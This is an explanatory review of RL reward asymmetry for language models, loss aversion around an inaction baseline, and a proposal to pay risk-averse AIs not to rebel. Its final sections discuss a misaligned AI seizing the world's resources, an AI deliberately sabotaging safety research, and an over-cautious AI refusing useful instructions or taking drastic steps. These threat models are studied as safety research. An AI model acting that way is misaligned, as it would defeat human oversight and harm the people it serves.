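This analysis seems to conflict with the finding that extra weight on failures makes implausible tokens more likely, but Zhu and colleagues analyse the gradient before an optimiser rescales it, while Decugis and colleagues include Adam. The length of training matters too. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone, which is consistent with a slow drift towards implausible tokens. The version that kept a tenth of the weight on right answers did not have this problem. Decugis and colleagues evaluated most of their models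 after 20,000 steps or more, which is long enough for a small drift to add up.

The results also show how much a baseline can matter. Rewards of 1 and 0 differ from rewards of 0 and −1 only by a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected policy-gradient update. In theory, then, the model trained on right answers and the one trained on wrong answers should have learned the same thing on average. The theory does not strictly apply to real training, which uses a limited number of answers, reuses each batch for several updates and limits the size of each update.

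### Answers from an older model

The advice about failures can reverse when a model learns from answers that an older version of it wrote. This often happens in large training systems, where some machines generate answers while others update the model. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) analysed a simple algorithm for this case in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm raises the log-probability of each old answer in proportion to its reward minus a baseline V. Increasing V shifts the emphasis from making good answers more likely to making bad ones less likely.

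They proved that the model improves and keeps a range of answers if the baseline V is below the older model's average reward. As V reaches that average, the range suddenly shrinks, usually to a single answer. Suppose the older model gave answer A 70 percent of the time for a reward of 0.6, answer B 10 percent of the time for a reward of 1, and answer C 20 percent of the time for a reward of 0. Its average reward was 0.52. By their formula, a baseline of 0 leads to a model that gives A 81 percent of the time and B 19 percent, and another round raises B to 28 percent. A baseline of 0.5 leads to a model that gives only A, so further training can't shift it toward B, which has the higher reward.

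Arnal and colleagues conclude that a model trained on an older model's answers should learn mainly from the successes, since it may never have made the older model's mistakes. Their experiments with Llama 8B and Qwen 3B supported this conclusion. However, a very low baseline slows learning.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) attribute the benefit of a lower baseline to imitation. Lowering the baseline by β adds β log π(y) to the objective for every answer y from an older version of the model, which rewards the model for staying close to that version. By the same reasoning, raising the baseline rewards it for moving away from all of those answers, whether right or wrong.

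In an outside comparison reported in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), training with a lowered baseline averaged 48.4 percent on seven mathematics tests, compared with 46.4 percent for GRPO. It did better than GRPO on four tests and worse on the other three, which were all sets of competition problems.

Decugis and colleagues list the method of Arnal and colleagues among those that favour failures, because they write the shift in the baseline with the opposite sign. The two papers also differ in substance, mostly because they address different questions. Arnal and colleagues ask which baseline is safe when answers are old, while Decugis and colleagues ask how to stop a model from becoming too certain of its own successes. A system with old answers and falling entropy has both problems, and the two papers recommend opposite changes. Even equal weights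 on right and wrong answers may not stay equal in such a system. *ASymPO* (2026) explains that when training ignores how likely the older model was to give each answer, the updates from right and wrong answers can become unbalanced even though the advantages add up to zero.

### Rare successes and common failures

Gu and colleagues found an apparent exception to the rule that reinforcing successes lowers entropy. In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, they started with fixed advantages of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, then applied GRPO's scaling to only the right answers or only the wrong ones. Both changes raised accuracy, but scaling the right answers raised entropy, while scaling the wrong answers lowered it.

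The scaling depends on how hard a question is. A right answer has an advantage of 1.73 if the model solves the question 25 percent of the time, but only 0.58 if it solves it 75 percent of the time. This moves weight from the model's habitual successes to its unusual ones, which probably explains why entropy rises. Dividing by δ, by contrast, changes the balance by the same factor on every question. (Both papers call their method AsymGRPO, although the methods are different.)

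The scaling weakens the penalty for wrong answers on hard questions and strengthens it on easy ones. At a solve rate of 25 percent, for example, the penalty falls from 1 to 0.58. Gu and colleagues suggest that the weaker penalty helps because wrong answers often share long passages with right ones, so penalizing a wrong answer also makes the right one less likely. The benefit disappeared when they used a steeper scaling, which lowers the penalty in this example to 0.44. The penalty was then too weak to train the model out of its common mistakes.

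They also tried raising entropy directly by adding a bonus for more random choices. Entropy rose, but accuracy improved less than with the scaled right answers, and the model solved few additional questions. So the source of the entropy matters more than its level, which agrees with the findings of Decugis and colleagues.

The weight on hard questions can affect training even when right and wrong answers keep equal gradient mass. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) divided each advantage by the question's solve rate. A single right answer out of 16 then gets an advantage of 15, and a wrong answer always gets −1, even if the whole group is wrong. With this weighting, a model learning an arithmetic game from scratch reached about 80 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent under GRPO. Models that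 could already reason well before reinforcement learning showed no notable difference. Researchers who change the weight on failures and the weight on hard questions in the same experiment can therefore attribute the result to the wrong change.

### A bounded loss-averse advantage

Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, took the weight directly from prospect theory. They replaced each advantage A with

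1.25 tanh(0.8A) when A ≥ 0, and 2 tanh(0.8A) when A < 0,

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens at −1 and 1. A loss counts 1.6 times as much as an equal gain at every size, and no advantage can go above 1.25 or below −2. The limits are useful because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can turn a small difference in reward into a very large advantage.

The limits also offset the loss aversion in some groups. In a group with six right answers and two wrong ones, their respective advantages change only from 0.58 and −1.73 to 0.54 and −1.76. With two right and six wrong, they change from 1.73 and −0.58 to 1.10 and −0.86. The function therefore has the most effect on questions where the model usually fails.

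The models had to follow instructions with up to six requirements, such as a fixed ending or a forbidden word, and the reward was the share of requirements they met. Often every answer in a group met the same number of requirements, which gives GRPO no training signal. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues therefore added a second reference point at half the requirements. If every answer meets one of four requirements, each now gets an advantage of about −0.27.

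Each part was tested on Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. In 9 of 12 comparisons, models trained with the loss-averse function alone met every requirement more often than those trained with GRPO. With eight answers per group, Gemma's score on one standard test rose from 62.4 to 65.8 percent, while Llama's score on another fell from 58.9 to 57.6.

They also reversed the weights so that gains counted for more, and found no consistent improvement over GRPO. They conclude that loss aversion helped, not just the limits on the advantages. The evidence is modest, since the loss-averse version only matched or slightly exceeded GRPO's training reward. A version with the same limits but equal weights would have been a clearer comparison.

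The loss-averse function also moved the model further from its starting point. Raising the penalty for this movement from 0.01 to 0.025 on answers with negative advantages corrected this and kept entropy higher. Training became unstable when the researchers raised the second reference point to halfway between the group's average and a perfect score. Entropy rose sharply and the reward fell well below GRPO's. A high reference point makes most advantages negative, so this is the same effect Decugis and colleagues found with extra weight on failures.

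### Whether penalties teach lasting dispositions

A penalty might suppress a behaviour during training without giving the model a lasting disposition to avoid it. Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, argues in the essay *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions* (2022) that rewarding an AI for protecting people is better than penalising it for killing them.

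Turner argues that learned habits grow because each success reinforces the steps that led to it. A baby who likes juice first learns to drink it when it is in front of her, then to turn towards it, and later to walk to where it is. The habit spreads to more situations and becomes part of her planning. A habit of not killing lacks this reinforcement, because nothing happens when it works. It may stay a simple reflex that the agent learns to plan around when pursuing its other goals. A wish to protect people could grow the way the wish for juice does.

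A penalty for harm and a reward for avoiding it can differ only by a constant. They then have the same optimal policies, but they may teach a model different behaviour during training, before its policy is optimal. The same is true of moving the zero point of a reward scale.

The experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports the reply, since their two one-sided rewards differed only by a constant and produced clearly different models. It gives less support to Turner's preference for rewards, because the penalties preserved more of what the model could already do than the rewards, which narrowed it to a few kinds of solution. However, the gains from penalties alone faded with longer training, and adding a small amount of positive reinforcement prevented this.

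The mathematics of these methods partly supports Turner's view. The model learns from a penalty only when it does the wrong thing. If it takes a harmful action in 1 percent of its answers, 92 percent of groups of eight contain no example of that action, and those groups don't teach the model to avoid it. Without a baseline, a reward for good conduct would reinforce almost every answer. Under GRPO, however, the answers in an equally good group all have an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from that group with either a reward or a penalty.

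Successes continue to be reinforced when the reference point does not follow the group's average. With the second reference point in *MDP-GRPO*, when all eight answers in a group meet all four requirements, each gets an advantage of about +0.23. However, continued reinforcement of successes also lowers entropy, so a disposition trained this way might last longer but leave the model with fewer ways to act on it.

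The hot stove effect is also a reason to expect prohibitions to last, since avoidance can continue after the penalty that caused it ends. Later training on other tasks could still erase the avoidance by changing the same parameters.

None of these experiments measured how long a disposition lasts. They tested models on mathematics, programming and instruction-following, but did not then train them for something else. A direct test would teach two copies of a model the same behaviour, one by penalty and one by reward, until both performed it equally well. It would then train both on a task where the behaviour lowers reward and compare how quickly it disappears in each.

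## Loss aversion about one's own effect on the world

An inaction baseline measures an agent by the difference it makes. If making things worse counts for more than making them better, the agent is loss-averse about that difference. This can make it choose an option that is plainly worse for everyone affected, even though the loss aversion looks like ordinary caution. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) sets out the problem for people who want to do good, and the argument applies equally to artificial agents.

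### Preferring a dominated option

Suppose a van is about to take medicine to patients along a valley road. Either the valley road or the mountain road is blocked, with equal chance, and nobody knows which. An agent can leave the van alone, send one extra dose by drone (option A) or redirect the van to the mountain road (option B). The table shows how many patients get medicine, with the difference from doing nothing in brackets:

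| Option | Valley road blocked | Valley road clear | Score with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A: extra dose by drone | 1 (+1) | 11 (+1) | +1 |
| B: mountain road | 12 (+12) | 1 (−9) | −3 |

B stochastically dominates A. Both options are certain to reach at least 1 patient, both have an even chance of reaching at least 11, and only B can reach 12. Anyone who cares only about how many patients get medicine should therefore choose B. But the loss of 9 counts double, so B scores (12 − 18)/2 = −3 and the agent chooses A. It would choose A at any λ above 10/9 (about 1.11).

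The score depends on which outcome occurs when the valley road is blocked and which occurs when it is clear, although this makes no difference to the patients' overall prospects. If B reached 1 patient when the road was blocked and 12 when it was clear, the differences would be +1 and +2, and B would score higher than A. Loss aversion with a fixed reference point avoids this problem. With a target of 5 patients and λ = 2, A scores (−8 + 6)/2 = −1 and B scores (7 − 8)/2 = −0.5, so the agent chooses B.

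Greaves and colleagues use an example without losses. Doing nothing has a value of 10 or 0, A has a value of 20 or 10, and B has a value of 10 or 20 + x. A always makes a difference of 10, while B makes a difference of 0 or 20 + x. An agent whose utility is the square root of the difference prefers A whenever x is below 20, although B dominates A for any positive x. (The paper gives the limit as 2.5, but the formula gives 20.) A utility function with only a kink at zero would not produce this result, because neither option can leave the world worse than doing nothing. A loss-averse agent makes the mistake only when an option might do harm, as most useful actions might.

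The paper's real-life case is a donor with $1,000 to give and two charities to choose from, each with a 50 percent chance of achieving nothing. Giving everything to the slightly better charity does more good on average. Many donors would still split the money, which cuts the chance of achieving nothing to about 25 percent. Greaves and colleagues suspect that these donors want their own lives to be meaningful. They say this wish isn't pure benevolence, but they don't claim it is always wrong.

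### Many copies of one agent

The problem gets worse when several agents reason this way. In another of the paper's examples, two people each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. The risky one saves four lives or none, and if both people choose it, exactly one of them succeeds. Each person prefers the safe project if its harm is small enough. Together they then save four lives and do the harm twice, when choosing the risky project would have saved four lives for certain without the harm.

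Suppose that 1,000 copies of the medicine agent work in 1,000 districts, and that the valley road is blocked in exactly half of them. If every copy chooses A, 1,000 more patients get medicine than if the copies do nothing. If every copy chooses B, 500 × 12 − 500 × 9 = 1,500 more patients do. Each copy gives A a score of +1 and B a score of −3, so they all choose A, which guarantees that 500 fewer patients get medicine than if they had all chosen B. If the roads are instead blocked independently of one another, B has about a 93 percent chance of doing better overall. With 10,000 copies, that chance rises to more than 99.999 percent.

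Greaves and colleagues call the general problem strong collective defeat. A combination of choices is stable if no agent would want to change its own choice. Strong collective defeat occurs when the agents agree on the probabilities, but every stable combination is certain to turn out no better, and possibly worse, than some other combination. This cannot happen to agents that maximise the expected value of the same utility function. The combination with the highest expected utility is stable, because no agent can improve on it by switching, and no other combination can be better in every state.

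People can also defeat one another's aims because their beliefs or attitudes to risk differ. Copies of one agent share both, so in the medicine example the baseline causes the problem.

One remedy is to apply loss aversion to the difference that all the copies make together. The copies then compare a gain of 1,500 with a gain of 1,000 and choose B. As with a weight on the whole return, gains and losses can offset each other before losses get extra weight. But Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only these agents. If it includes everyone, the agents are close to caring about the state of the world itself.

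### Changing the comparison

A loss-averse comparison with doing nothing also favours inaction. Suppose an action changes which of two equally likely days has a storm, preventing a loss of 1 in one case and causing a loss of 1 in the other. With λ = 2, the action scores −0.5 although it does no harm on average. The agent can even refuse both to take a gamble and to stop someone else from taking it. If a colleague is about to take a gamble that is equally likely to gain or lose 10, stopping the colleague also gains or loses 10 compared with doing nothing, so it scores −5. If the agent took the gamble instead, that would score −5 too.

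One reply is to have the agent score the option against doing nothing, score doing nothing against the option, and subtract the second score from the first. With a kinked function, this turns a difference of d into (1 + λ)d whether d is positive or negative, so gains and losses count equally. B scores 4.5 and A scores 3, so the agent chooses correctly, but it is no longer loss averse.

An S-shaped curve that flattens in both directions keeps some caution and removes the bias towards inaction, since equal gains and losses cancel, but it doesn't restore stochastic dominance. If the score is the arctangent of the difference, A gets 0.79 and B gets 0.01, because a gain of 12 and a loss of 9 are both on the flat parts of the curve and nearly cancel.

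The agent can solve the dominance problem by sorting each option's outcomes from worst to best and comparing them in that order with the sorted outcomes of doing nothing. Doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 1 and 11, and B gives 1 and 12. B's differences are +1 and +2, so it scores 1.5 and beats A, which scores 1. An action that only changes which day has a storm scores zero, because its sorted outcomes are the same as those of doing nothing.

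But sorting hides harm that an agent designed to avoid side effects should notice. In the earlier example, a visitor has a 10 percent chance of knocking over a vase. If a robot stops the visitor but is just as likely to break the vase itself, the sorted outcomes stay the same. The robot therefore gets no penalty, even when it breaks a vase that would have survived.

A designer could also stop giving inaction a special role, for example by comparing each option with one drawn at random from those available. In the medicine example with λ = 2, the average scores are −1.67 for A, −2.5 for B and −3.17 for doing nothing, so the agent still chooses A. Removing the option of doing nothing, which the agent would not have chosen anyway, changes the averages to −3 for A and −2.25 for B, so the agent switches to B.

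Using the option with the highest average as the baseline avoids the dominated choice but again removes all caution. That option scores zero against itself, and any other option scores zero or less, so the agent simply maximises the average.

### When the caution is still useful

An agent can often estimate its own effects much better than the state of the whole world. A cleaning robot can predict whether it will break a vase, but it can't estimate the total value of everything in the city. Loss aversion about its own effects may therefore be a practical rule even if the designer ultimately cares about total value.

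The rule is safer when the agent's results are unrelated to what would happen without it. B dominated A because it gained 12 exactly when nobody would have been reached if the agent had done nothing. If a separate coin toss decided whether 0 or 10 patients would be reached without the agent, B would lead to totals of 22, 12, 1 or −9, and A to 11 or 1. B would no longer dominate A, because its worst total would be lower. (A negative total is possible for money, though not for patients.) A designer could therefore use this form of caution for ordinary household tasks but avoid it for agents meant mainly to prevent disasters, since their actions help most when inaction would be worst.

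Designers also have a moral reason to treat an agent's own effects differently. Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and a company may be liable for what its robot breaks but not for what the robot fails to save. A designer who wants to keep the agent from doing harm can accept that it will choose a dominated option.

### Risk aversion over total wealth

MacAskill later co-wrote a proposal with Elliott Thornley for a kind of caution that needs no baseline. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse about money and other resources, with the utility function

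u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

Here w is the agent's total wealth, including the present value of payments it expects, and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. With α = 0.01 per dollar, wealth of $100 has a utility of 0.63 and wealth of $200 has a utility of 0.86. Utility never exceeds 1. For this agent, a 50% chance of $100 is worth about as much as a certain $38.

Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent makes the same choices however rich it is. To see why, suppose it owns w and a gamble adds x. Its utility falls short of the maximum by

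e^(−α(w + x)) = e^(−αw) × e^(−αx).

The agent's goal is to minimize the average shortfall. The factor e^(−αw) is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. Independent random income also drops out, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. A designer can therefore tell whether the agent chose correctly without knowing the agent's estimate of its wealth, or whether that estimate includes the money of other copies. A loss-averse agent's choices, in contrast, depend on its reference point.

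This function also respects stochastic dominance, because more wealth always has higher utility. But the curve has to apply to the total. In the medicine example with α = 0.1 per patient, an agent that applies the curve to the total number of patients prefers B, while one that applies it to the difference from doing nothing still prefers A.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

The proposal is a safeguard in case an AI system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suppose such an AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance of seizing control of the world's resources and will end up with nothing if it fails. Humans offer to pay it for cooperating, and it believes they are 51 percent likely to keep their promise. If it cared only about the amount of resources it would get on average, they would have to offer it almost everything.

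With α = 0.01, success has a utility of at most 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5. A promised payment of x dollars is worth 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x is above about $393. Forethought converts this to a wage of about 10 cents a day. In general, if p is the probability of payment and q is the probability of a successful rebellion, the payment has to be at least

x = (1/α) ln[p/(p − q)].

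When q is 50 percent, the payment is about $81 if p is 90 percent and about $622 if p is 50.1 percent. If p is no higher than q, the formula doesn't give a payment that is certain to be enough.

With kinked loss aversion, the value function keeps rising in a straight line above the reference point, so a half chance of a large enough prize is worth more than any modest payment. The exponential curve has an upper limit, so an agent can prefer a modest payment however large the prize is.

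α does not have to be exact. At α = 0.000001, the necessary payment rises to about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be affordable for a very capable AI. But an AI that is too risk-averse might prefer a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 percent chance of earning $394. With these numbers, it would steal if α were above about 0.07.

Forethought argues that such an AI could still do useful work. Companies already use bonuses to make cautious traders take reasonable risks with the company's money. Humans could also pay a misaligned AI to reveal its real goals, or to do safety research that it would otherwise deliberately do badly.

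#### Building the curve into training

Forethought suggests offering AI systems real gambles for small sums and rewarding choices that fit the curve. It also proposes a method called Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, in which an AI receives money during ordinary training. Without discounting, the payment P for a reward r satisfies

u(A + P) − u(A) = βr,

where A is what the AI already has and β is a small constant. When these changes in utility are added up over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping. The AI's final utility is then its starting utility plus β times its return. The policy with the highest expected return therefore also has the highest expected utility.

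With α and β both 0.01, a reward of 1 earns the AI about $1.01 when it has nothing and $2.76 when it has $100. The payments grow because each extra dollar adds less utility than the last.

This method does not guarantee that the AI will care about money in the intended way, because an AI that ignores the payments and maximises its reward would do equally well in training. The method also has no effect on risk attitudes when the return can take only two values, since any AI would then try to get the higher one as often as possible, whatever its attitude to risk. Forethought suggests letting the AI bet on its own success in such tasks.

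### Objections to the proposal

The most serious limit is that the AI has to think payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. A very powerful AI might be almost certain that it could rebel successfully, and Forethought accepts that the proposal would then fail. Forethought hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker systems that could help align later ones. Those systems also have to trust the offer, which is difficult when developers control most of what they see and often test them with fake offers.

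The curve also becomes worryingly steep for large losses. With α = 0.01, an AI would give up an almost certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing 2,000 units of what it values. If it cared about human welfare in this way, it might refuse useful instructions or take drastic steps to prevent unlikely disasters.

Forethought answers that a paid AI can use its money to soften a disaster. Even in a very bad outcome, an extra $394 removes about 98 percent of the lost utility if the money can still buy what the AI values. The AI therefore prefers a slightly higher chance of softening a disaster to a slightly lower chance of preventing it completely. But when the original risk is very small, an instruction could multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would then need to be more than 99.9 percent sure of having the money when disaster struck. Forethought therefore advises developers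 not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

An intelligent AI might also reject its own risk aversion as unreasonable, since it prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the whole universe. Forethought replies that these preferences are consistent, so nobody can exploit the AI through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. And if the AI refuses a gamble once, it also refuses any number of independent repetitions of it.

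This makes the AI predictable but extremely cautious. A coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100 gains $50 on average, yet an AI with α = 0.01 would pay about $35 to avoid it. It would also pay more than $35,000 to avoid 1,000 such tosses, which would almost certainly earn it around $50,000. An agent that applies loss aversion of λ = 2 to the total return would accept the series.

### From small stakes to very large ones

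Developers can train an AI on gambles with stakes of a few dollars, but not on real opportunities to take over the world. The proposal therefore works only if risk aversion carries over from small stakes to enormous ones.

Current models are somewhat risk-averse without special training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the share of a gamble's average payoff that models would give up for certainty. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, this share rose from about 5 percent at the lowest stakes to about 15 percent at $10 million. For GPT 5.6 Sol, it rose from zero at $10 to about 8 percent. Forethought's target is far more risk-averse. An AI with α = 0.01 would value a coin toss for $20 million at only $69, giving up more than 99.99 percent of the average payoff.

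Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether training closes this gap. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on choices with prizes of up to $100, using α = 0.01 to decide which answers were correct. They then described choices with astronomically large prizes, in which a safe option stood for cooperation and a risky one for rebellion. The stakes in the two sets differed by up to 98 orders of magnitude. The table shows how often the model chose to cooperate at the largest stakes:

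| Training method | Chose to cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating correct answers | about 70% |
| Imitation, including questions with tied options | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | 52% |
| Activation steering (adjusting the model's internal signals as it runs) | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. A separate reward model scored the correct reasoning above a flawed alternative in 99.6 percent of pairs, but recognising good reasoning is easier than producing it. They conclude that the training is not yet reliable enough to serve as a safeguard. Even with the best methods, the model passed up cooperation about 30 percent of the time. The choices were also hypothetical, so the results can't show what a model would do if it could really seize resources.

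Models trained this way may also have learned the format of the questions along with the attitude to risk. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to avoid this by describing the desired character in a short text, which included the line "I am risk-averse, not timid". They trained models to behave as if this text were always in the prompt, without showing them the test's menus of options and probabilities.

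Four models, two from the Qwen family and two from Gemma, were trained and then given altered versions of the test, such as one that required a decision through a software tool. On these versions, the best character-trained variants of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for the same two models trained with the methods of Zhang and colleagues. Without a menu of options, models trained with those methods often put their whole budget into the gamble.

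The comparison is biased in favour of character training, because Dhoot and colleagues picked the best of twelve versions for each model. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and refused every favourable gamble in a test near the point of indifference.

As a side effect of character training, all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards to later ones. This could undermine some of the deals Forethought has in mind. Because humans may need years to judge whether safety research is any good, Forethought suggests promising an AI about $633 in five years instead of $394 now. An AI that cares mainly about immediate rewards would find that promise less attractive.
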